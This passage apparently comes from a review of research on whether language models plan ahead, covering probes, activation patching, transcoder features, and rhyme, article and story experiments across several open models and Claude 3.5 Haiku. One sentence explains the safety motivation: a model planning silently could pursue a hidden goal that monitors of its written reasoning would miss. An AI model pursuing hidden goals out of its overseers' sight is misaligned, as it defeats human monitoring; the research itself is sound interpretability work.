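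On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a network that could not read earlier positions. The myopic network thus kept 94 percent of the reduction in loss that context provides. Another network took its earlier hidden states from the finished ordinary model, so all of its own computation could go toward predicting the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model seems to lose very little accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones.

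Pre-caching became more important in larger models. In the Pythia family, with models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from the 70-million model upward. Training started from pretrained weights, so part of the gap may reflect how much myopic training had to undo.

A small myopia gap is not evidence against the kind of lookahead in the soft Bellman equation. If a network represents "accountant" and therefore writes "an", its prediction improves at the current position, so myopic training rewards this as much as ordinary training does. Pre-caching computes features that are useful only later, whereas backward planning uses a representation of a later word immediately. A network could therefore do a lot of either one without doing the other.

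### Attributes of a whole response

The hidden states of a prompt also reveal something about the response as a whole. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of them instruction-tuned and four not. The probes were small neural networks that predicted six attributes of the coming response:

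- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a mathematics problem
- which animal a story would introduce
- which option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would be right

The probes' predictions of answer length and number of steps correlated with the true values, strongly in the instruction-tuned models. Their predictions of the other four attributes beat chance, which was 25 percent for the four animals, 20 percent for the five options and 50 percent for the last two attributes. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though less well. Within each model family, larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, gave better predictions of length and animal. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate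 the length of their own answers, the estimates were far worse than the probes' predictions.

They conclude that models plan part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt. But they took the most likely token at every step, which makes each response a fixed function of its prompt, so a good enough program could predict all six attributes from the prompt alone. For example, a request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for the capital of France, and a probe can use that difference whether or not the network has planned anything. Beating chance therefore doesn't show that the network has planned. A stricter baseline would be a probe that sees only the prompt's words, or one trained on the hidden states of an untrained network, as in the chess study by Jenner and colleagues.

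To get more examples, Dong and colleagues also cut responses off several tokens before the revealing word and used the hidden states at the cut, so the scores may not reflect prompts alone. When they applied the probes at successive points in stories and in answers to medical questions, accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret the dip as a phase of more local writing between an initial plan and its completion. The network can still read the prompt's hidden states at any time, so it would not need to copy a plan forward. But the rise near the end does not require a plan, since by then the text itself gives more clues.

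Dong and colleagues leave open whether these representations influence the response. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. They gave each model 1,000 story openings, asked it to add a sentence introducing a new animal, and kept the stories in which the model chose one of its four most common animals. Their probes on Llama-3-8B, the only model that both studies used, had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. The scores were near 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models.

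They then paired prompts that had led to different animals. While a model continued the first prompt, they replaced the hidden states of that prompt's last token, at every layer, with those from the second prompt. If these states determined the animal, the story should now introduce the second prompt's animal. This happened less than 10 percent of the time in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The swap had an effect more often in Llama-3-8B than in the other models.

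So the probe can predict the animal from hidden states that have little effect on it. The network could still have a plan elsewhere, because it can read the rest of the first prompt, which the experiment did not change. But the stories show little sign of one. In an example from Hanna and Ameisen, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the model did not need to select a fox before it wrote "small, curious".

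### The coming paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode entire paragraphs from a model's hidden states. They define a model as planning at the scale of paragraphs if someone can decode information about a paragraph from the model's hidden states before the model writes it. They acknowledge that a complex probe might infer a plan that isn't there, and that failing to decode a plan would not prove that there is none.

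In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote multi-paragraph texts, and the researchers took its hidden states at the blank line between two paragraphs. They decoded these states in two ways. In the first, which requires no training, they transplanted the states into an otherwise empty context and let the model continue. In the second, they trained a linear map from the states to a vector that summarises the next paragraph, and a separate model turned that vector back into text. For comparison, they also had the model continue from only the first few tokens of the real paragraph and, separately, rewrite the paragraph with the full preceding text available.

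| | Transplanted states | Linear map | First tokens revealed | Full preceding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the real paragraph | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 (5 tokens) | 0.82 |
| Related subject or closer | 43% | 76% | 51% (10 tokens) | 99% |
| At least moderate shared detail | 15% | 3% | 17% (5 tokens) | 79% |

With an empty context, the similarity was 0.20, and only 4 percent of paragraphs had a related subject. The linear map usually recovers the subject but loses the details. The transplant often misses the subject altogether but sometimes recovers specific details. Both methods achieve about the same similarity as revealing the paragraph's first five tokens.

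A hidden state that represented only the topic of the text so far would also beat an empty context, because neighbouring paragraphs tend to share a topic. Another experiment, with Gemma-2-9B, controls for this by pairing paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. Text decoded from the tokens just before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second topic, compared with 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

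The hidden state at the break represents the new topic, which the network needs there anyway to choose the paragraph's first word. Pochinkov and colleagues take the low similarity before the break as moderate evidence that Gemma plans fairly little beyond the paragraph it is generating.

They also tried to decode an outline of the whole response from Llama's hidden states at the end of the prompt. The decoded outline matched the subject at least moderately in 54 percent of cases, but only 24 percent of outlines shared even minimal details with the real outline. The prompt usually makes the subject clear, so the poor match on details is better evidence of how much the hidden states encode about the coming response.

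### How far the connection extends

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training a probe to predict a chosen target. They compress groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes and count how often each pair of codes occurs together. From these counts they calculate the mutual information between two groups A and B:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))]

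where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. Mutual information measures how much one code reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose there are two codes in each group, all equally common. If the codes always match, the mutual information is log 2, or 0.69. If they match 75 percent of the time, it is 0.13, and if they match half the time, it is zero.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measure the mutual information between two groups of hidden states. The first group contains the hidden states of the whole prefix, from every layer but the last. The second is the last layer's hidden state at a later position, from which the network computes a later token. If the mutual information stays high as this position moves further away, the prefix's hidden states contain information about distant choices. The absolute values depend on how the hidden states are compressed, so the researchers compare values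 only within an experiment.

They trained a separate small transformer on each task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. On a path-finding task, where the network had to connect a fixed start node to a fixed goal, the mutual information stayed high along the path. For paths of four nodes, the prefix had more mutual information with the second intermediate node than with the first. The researchers suggest that the network may work backward from the goal, but note that the later node may be less uncertain given the edges.

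Ordinary next-token training reached 92 percent accuracy on these short paths and 60 percent on paths of six nodes. It can therefore learn some path-finding tasks, although the networks that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained on path-star graphs never got beyond chance. Training to predict several tokens at once raised accuracy on the longer paths to 85 percent, but it had no consistent effect on the mutual information across the tasks.

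The counting objection applies to this measure as well. If one prefix starts counting in twos and another in tens, the prefix predicts much about the number five steps later, although neither sequence needs planning. The short horizon on the grammar is also ambiguous, because a grammar allows many continuations and the tenth token may depend mostly on tokens generated after the prefix. Even a network that weighed every continuation correctly could then have little information about which one it would generate. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

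### Continuations that the model does not write

A soft value sums over all possible continuations, so predicting the single continuation a model writes is at best a partial test of whether the model represents that value. As in the earlier example of ten continuations against one, the most likely text can begin with the less likely first token, so a network that represented only that text would favour the wrong token.

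Dong and colleagues use probes that predict the attributes of a single response to each prompt. They suggest training probes to predict how an attribute varies over many sampled responses, which would come closer to what a soft value requires, but they haven't tried it.

The path-finding experiments test for alternatives. Each graph had two correct paths with no intermediate nodes in common, and a decoy path that shared none with either. For problems that the network solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the mutual information between the prefix's hidden states and the correct path that the network did not write. They divided this by the mutual information between the same hidden states and the decoy path. The ratio should be about 1 if the network only stored the graph, without working out which paths reach the goal.

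| Training | Paths of four nodes | Paths of six nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 1.45 |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 1.82 |

All four ratios are above 1, so the hidden states contain more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. This would be expected if the network evaluates several continuations before choosing one, which is closer to computing a soft value than to forecasting a single response. The ratios don't show that the network adds up the values of those continuations.

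The result may also come largely from the first step. If the training answers include both kinds of correct path, a network that predicts them well must give both first nodes a high probability. Its hidden states must therefore contain information about the first node of the unused path, even if they contain nothing about the rest. The codes summarise whole paths, so the ratios can't distinguish a network that has traced both paths to the goal from one that has only identified two good first steps.

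## Interventions that test for planning inside language models

Decoding studies can show that a model's hidden states contain information about later words, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden states while the model is writing and see how the text changes. If the model wrote "an" because it was planning to write "accountant", then removing its representation of "accountant" should make "an" less likely.

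### The two effects of a plan

Hanna and Ameisen accept only causal evidence of planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce both that word (forward planning) and the words that prepare for it (backward planning).

In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", the first effect occurs without the second. The network may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would follow "Texas" whichever city was the capital, so the representation of Austin probably didn't cause the network to write "is". The second effect isn't enough by itself either. A representation that makes "an" more likely without affecting the noun could just encode a preference for "an".

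### Features, ablation and steering

It is hard to remove a single concept such as "accountant" from a network, because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates one of the model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. From the layer's input h, the transcoder computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

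and then estimates the layer's output as W_dec z + b_dec. Here f is a simple nonlinear function, and the matrices W and vectors b are learned. The training favours solutions in which almost every entry of z is zero on any given input. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally it responds to only one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the tokens whose logits it raises most.

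Ablation sets a feature to zero. Steering strengthens or suppresses a feature, or adds another vector to a hidden state. Steering doesn't require a transcoder, because the vector can be the difference between the average hidden states on two kinds of text. Activation patching replaces a whole hidden state with one from another input. Jenner and colleagues used it on the chess network.

All of these methods can mislead. A strong intervention may put the network into a state it would never reach on its own. Adding a "green" feature just before the last word of a line would make "green" likely even in a network that never plans. The more informative experiments intervene well before the target word and compare the result with the effect of intervening on random features.

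### A rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only when it reached the last word, based on cues about both sound and meaning.

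The researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features across all the model's layers and traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". An important group of these features was active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped produce that word at the end of the line.

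When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. In the original line, the "rabbit" features activated features that usually precede comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". This is evidence of both forward and backward planning. In another test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from a different poem, trying each position in turn. Only the intervention at the line break changed the final word.

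They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting the "green" feature led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the mention of a meadow makes "green" a natural ending. One of the printed "rabbit" examples ends with "a timid hare", so the injected feature may sometimes represent a meaning rather than an exact word.

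The 70 percent figure measures how often the model can write towards a word someone else has chosen, not how often it chooses such a word itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some features, or that the model doesn't always plan. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as existence proofs.

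### Planning and improvising in a smaller model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the Haiku result into criteria that a partly automated procedure can check. A feature counts as a planning feature if it meets two conditions:

- A later token is among those whose logits the feature raises most.
- Subtracting the feature early on changes the next token, changes at least one token between there and the later one, and removes the later token from the text.

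If a feature for a later token matters only immediately before that token, they call it improvisation.

They gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. It generated "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes and makes sense, but no features met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". A good couplet is therefore not enough to show planning.

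Nainani and colleagues then applied the procedure to 60 short Python tasks that the model could solve, and found a mixture of planning and improvisation. In one task, the model sorted a list of pairs by their second element, using the expression `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature that promotes "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma before this expression. Subtracting the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In another task, the model used a closed formula containing the factor (n+2). Subtracting features that promote "2" made it switch to a recursive attempt that gave wrong answers.

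These examples are suggestive, but subtracting a feature can remove a later token indirectly. Once the model has closed the bracket, it has no place to put the "1", so a feature that only promoted the comma would have passed the same test. The only evidence that the feature concerned "1" is the list of tokens whose logits it raises. In both examples, the earliest planning feature was in the network's first layer, so subtracting it might also have changed how the network processed the preceding text. Nainani and colleagues exclude some ambiguous cases, such as those where the later token already appears in the prompt or the steered output is nonsense.

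They also compared this model with its base version, which had not been instruction-tuned. The base model consistently solved the improvisation cases but did worse on the planning cases. They conclude that instruction tuning refined planning the base model already did.

### Choosing an article before its noun

The clearest evidence of backward planning concerns a single word. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". For each article, they measured recall, which is how often the model's most likely next word was that article when the prompt required it.

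All five models had a recall above 80 percent for "a", which is much more common in English than "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model was above 80 percent for "an". The two smallest always predicted "a", and the other two fell in between. Not knowing the coming word doesn't seem to explain the smaller models' errors. On the prompts about dogs leaving, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

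Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning features at the last word of each prompt. They selected active features that promoted the planned word or its beginning, and features with that word in at least five of their ten most activating texts. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promoted "an". Some of the less successful models also had planning features.

They tested these features with two interventions. On prompts where a model had chosen the correct article, they set the planning features to zero, and the probability of a correct "an" fell. On prompts where a model had failed, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither intervention had much effect when the correct article was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the network needs information about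 the noun only to override it. Setting random features to zero also sometimes did harm, but amplifying random features didn't help.

The "accountant" planning features work partly through other features, such as those that promote "an", rather than only by raising the logit of "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by holding all other features fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Ablating the planning features then did less harm, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it.

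Another possible objection is that the network treats "an accountant" as a single expression spanning several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the interventions also worked for "is" and "are", and that "is 1 dog" is unlikely to be a fixed expression. Their results were weaker for the Spanish articles. In all these tasks the target is only a word or two away.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer active planning features when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases. So the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models seem able to use a forecast of the noun, but often don't form a strong enough one.

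The more recent *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tests which property of the coming noun affects the article, using three models with one to three billion parameters. Kim and Lee first looked for a direction in the models' token embeddings that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from words beginning with a consonant sound. They fitted it to ordinary words such as "apple" and "banana" and tested it on words whose spelling is misleading, such as "hour" and "university". The direction correctly classified 41 of 41 words in Llama-3.2-3B, 39 of 41 in Qwen2.5-3B and 49 of 50 in Gemma-3-1B.

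Kim and Lee then invented tokens whose embeddings differed only along this direction. They put each token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …" and asked the model to continue the English translation after "I saw". As they moved the token from the consonant end of the direction to the vowel end, all three models went from strongly preferring "a" to preferring "an". The models had never seen these tokens before, so they couldn't have memorised an article for them. Kim and Lee also report that when the model chooses the article, it forecasts the coming noun and uses the noun's sound.

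This seems to conflict with the results for Qwen-3 models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, which always predicted "a". The difference may be that a translation prompt already contains the noun, while a job description requires the model to infer it. If so, a small model could have the last step of the mechanism, which picks the article based on the noun's sound, and still fail when it has to infer the noun.

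### Two answers about rhyme

In a couplet, the rhyme comes at the end of a whole line, so planning for it means looking further ahead. Two studies of open models reached different conclusions about whether the models do this.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. With the help of another model, they wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. To steer from one sound to another, they took the average hidden state on lines with the second sound, subtracted the average on lines with the first, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and kept the layer and position that worked best.

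The steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered models produced the natural one, except for the models that rhymed worst. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took the second lines the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model to supply a new last word. For example, they cut "trick" from the end of "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the line's wording leads towards a rhyme, the model should often choose a word with the same sound as the original, even without a first line to rhyme with. Every model did this more often than chance. Lines written under steering led towards the new sound about as often as unsteered lines led towards the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in these models, though weaker in the small ones.

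Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines, written by Qwen3-32B on 43 topics. Their 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 percent with a full rhyme, and about 80 percent when a matching vowel also counted. When they traced the features behind successful rhymes, the second line usually began with little sign of planning. Towards its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line made the network attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound.

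The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line by multiplying them by −3, and added the rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The two largest models wrote the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence that they plan ahead.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took the original second line and the one written under steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model complete both. If the wording of the steered line led up to the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce that rhyme after it. The model was about equally likely to produce it after either line. Without steering, the models produced the original rhyme nearly 100 percent of the time after the original line and about 60 percent after the steered one. This might mean that the original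 wording suited the original rhyme, but the researchers had included only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, which raises the first figure.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and compare the result with chance. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue to steer, so the network receives a strong signal about the rhyme whatever the second line says. Suppose a line's wording raises the probability of its rhyme sound from 5 to 15 percent when nothing else suggests a rhyme. The first test would detect this effect easily, but the second could miss it because steering alone already produces the new rhyme up to 40 percent of the time.

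The interventions also differ. Maar and colleagues used an average difference between hidden states, which includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of lines. Hanna and Ameisen changed only features that passed an automatic filter, which they say misses many rhyme features, so part of the original rhyme signal may have survived. Model choice probably matters less, because both studies include Qwen3, though Maar and colleagues also tested the Gemma models.

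The studies also differ in how much preparation counts as planning. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for most of the steering effect in the four couplets they examined. These heads usually influenced the next word only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found some features that prepare a short phrase such as "in the night". When they used such features to steer the beginnings of children's stories, the larger models more often wrote whole phrases that fitted the target word. However, few outputs were coherent, contained the word and also prepared for it. The results of both studies are compatible with models that prepare the last few words of a line, but they don't show that models usually compose the whole line around its rhyme, as Haiku did in the carrot couplet.

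Maar and colleagues also steered models towards particular answers to questions. In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that begins with a consonant made "a" more common and "an" less common. A model can show this effect and still always give "a" as its top prediction in Hanna and Ameisen's test. For example, if steering raises the probability of "an" from 5 to 20 percent, more sampled answers will contain "an", but the most likely article stays the same. A steering vector made from whole hidden states may also directly favour one article, a possibility that Hanna and Ameisen's direct-effect control addresses.

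Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning develops late because it is hard to learn and because teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" even when the network fails to predict it. They expect more pressure to plan when a model trains on its own output, because it must continue from its own earlier choices. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in the instruction-tuned models they tested, but instruction tuning changes many things at once.

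They study planning partly for safety reasons, because a model that can plan without writing anything down might pursue a hidden goal that people monitoring its written reasoning would miss. They saw little complex planning in Qwen-3 but recommend watching for it as models grow.

### The line break in other models

In Haiku, the planned words were active at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, other researchers test whether the line break plays the same role in 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each experiment uses two versions of a first line that differ in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While the model continues the first version, the researchers patch its hidden states at one token, replacing them with those from the second version, and count how often the new line rhymes with the second version's last word.

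| Percentage of lines that took the other rhyme | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the hidden state at the line break to choose its rhyme. Up to about layer 30, its output depended on the hidden state at the first line's rhyme word, and after that on the hidden state at the line break. Five attention heads carried most of the information between the two positions. In the large Qwen and Llama models, a probe could also read the coming rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break, but changing that state had almost no effect.

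Each percentage comes from five pairs of lines with 20 samples per pair, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be noise. The difference also shows that size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break.

The high figures for the last word are weak evidence of planning. The last word of the first line is part of the prompt, so changing it changes the task, and any model that rhymes has to use it, even if only when choosing the rhyming word. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the experiment shows where the network stores the rhyme sound and that this determines the final word, which is the forward condition. It doesn't test whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it.

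In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku position test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the first version, the prompt ended just before the rhyme word, and steering could change the rhyme at the last token but not at a line break. But random features also had their largest effect at the last token, so an intervention that works at only one position isn't by itself evidence of a plan. The rhyme features differed from the random ones in the size of their effect, at least in the two cases where steering was strong enough to change the generated text.

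In the second version, the model had to write the whole last line of a four-line poem, and Jacopin steered at the line break before it. With one set of features for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme hardly changed. When the injected word was "around", a typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends on the poem's rhyme.

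This failure could be due to the choice of features. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from the rhyme word, while Jacopin selected features that directly promote a word as output. Jacopin therefore ran a test that didn't depend on features. It replaced the line break's entire hidden state at every layer with the one from a poem that differed only in the last word of its third line. The new line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could be due to chance. The two hidden states did differ, so the line break contained some information about the rhyme word, but the network used it little or not at all to produce the rhyme.

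Jacopin calls this a boundary condition on the Haiku result rather than a refutation. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed reliably enough for the patching test. The result fits the finding that Gemma-3 models below 27 billion parameters don't use the line break. These smaller models may still prepare short phrases near the end of a line, using the rhyme word directly.

### Steering the events of a story

Stories allow tests of planning over much longer stretches of text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 stories with four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. Another model marked the main events and classified each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes on the hidden states at the end of an event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than base rates did. However, their advantage over predictors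 that saw only the text so far was clear only for the next event.

Jung and colleagues then used a probe for relationship events to steer OLMo-3.1-32B. They added the probe's direction to the hidden state at the end of the prompt and at every token after. With strong steering, the share of relationship events rose or fell as intended, but the writing got somewhat worse. In a smaller pilot with Gemma-4-31B, the same method gave no comparable control, even though the probe predicted the next event about as well.

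The OLMo result shows that the direction affects the content of stories. But the push continues throughout the story, so it could work by making each sentence slightly more about relationships. A test for planning would change the hidden state once, well before an event, then check whether the event changed and whether the sentences before it led up to the changed event.

### One planned word and a sum over continuations

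These interventions detect differences between models that all satisfy the soft Bellman equation. The smallest Qwen-3 model always prefers "a", while the largest usually switches to "an" when the noun requires it. The equation holds exactly for both, as it did for the bigram table, because it relates each model's next-token probabilities only to that model's own distribution over texts. It also holds before and after researchers set the "accountant" features to zero, so it can't be used to determine whether the network was using them.

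Evidence that a network plans a word doesn't show that it computes a soft value, either. A planned word is only one possible future, like the single responses that probes predict. Suppose that after "Someone who handles money is", the correct probabilities are 0.40 for "an accountant", 0.35 for "a bookkeeper" and 0.25 for "a cashier". A network that chooses the article to match the most likely noun would always write "an", when it should do so only 40 percent of the time.

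Hanna and Ameisen's prompts can't distinguish a network that picks one noun from one that weighs every noun, because each prompt was designed to suggest a specific word. The Haiku couplet is a slightly better test, since features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, but the network could still have picked one of the two. To show a weighted sum, an experiment would have to vary the strength of several candidates and check that the probability of each early word changes with their combined weight. The article preferences Kim and Lee measured did change gradually with the sound of the noun, as a weighted sum would require, but each prompt contained only one noun.

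Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' path-finding networks kept information about correct paths they didn't output, which suggests that some networks represent more than one future. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists several explanations for such signals. The hidden state may simply encode the connections in the graph, the network may have computed where each path leads, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the answer from other information. More than one of these can be true at once, but only computing where each path leads would require the network to evaluate alternatives.
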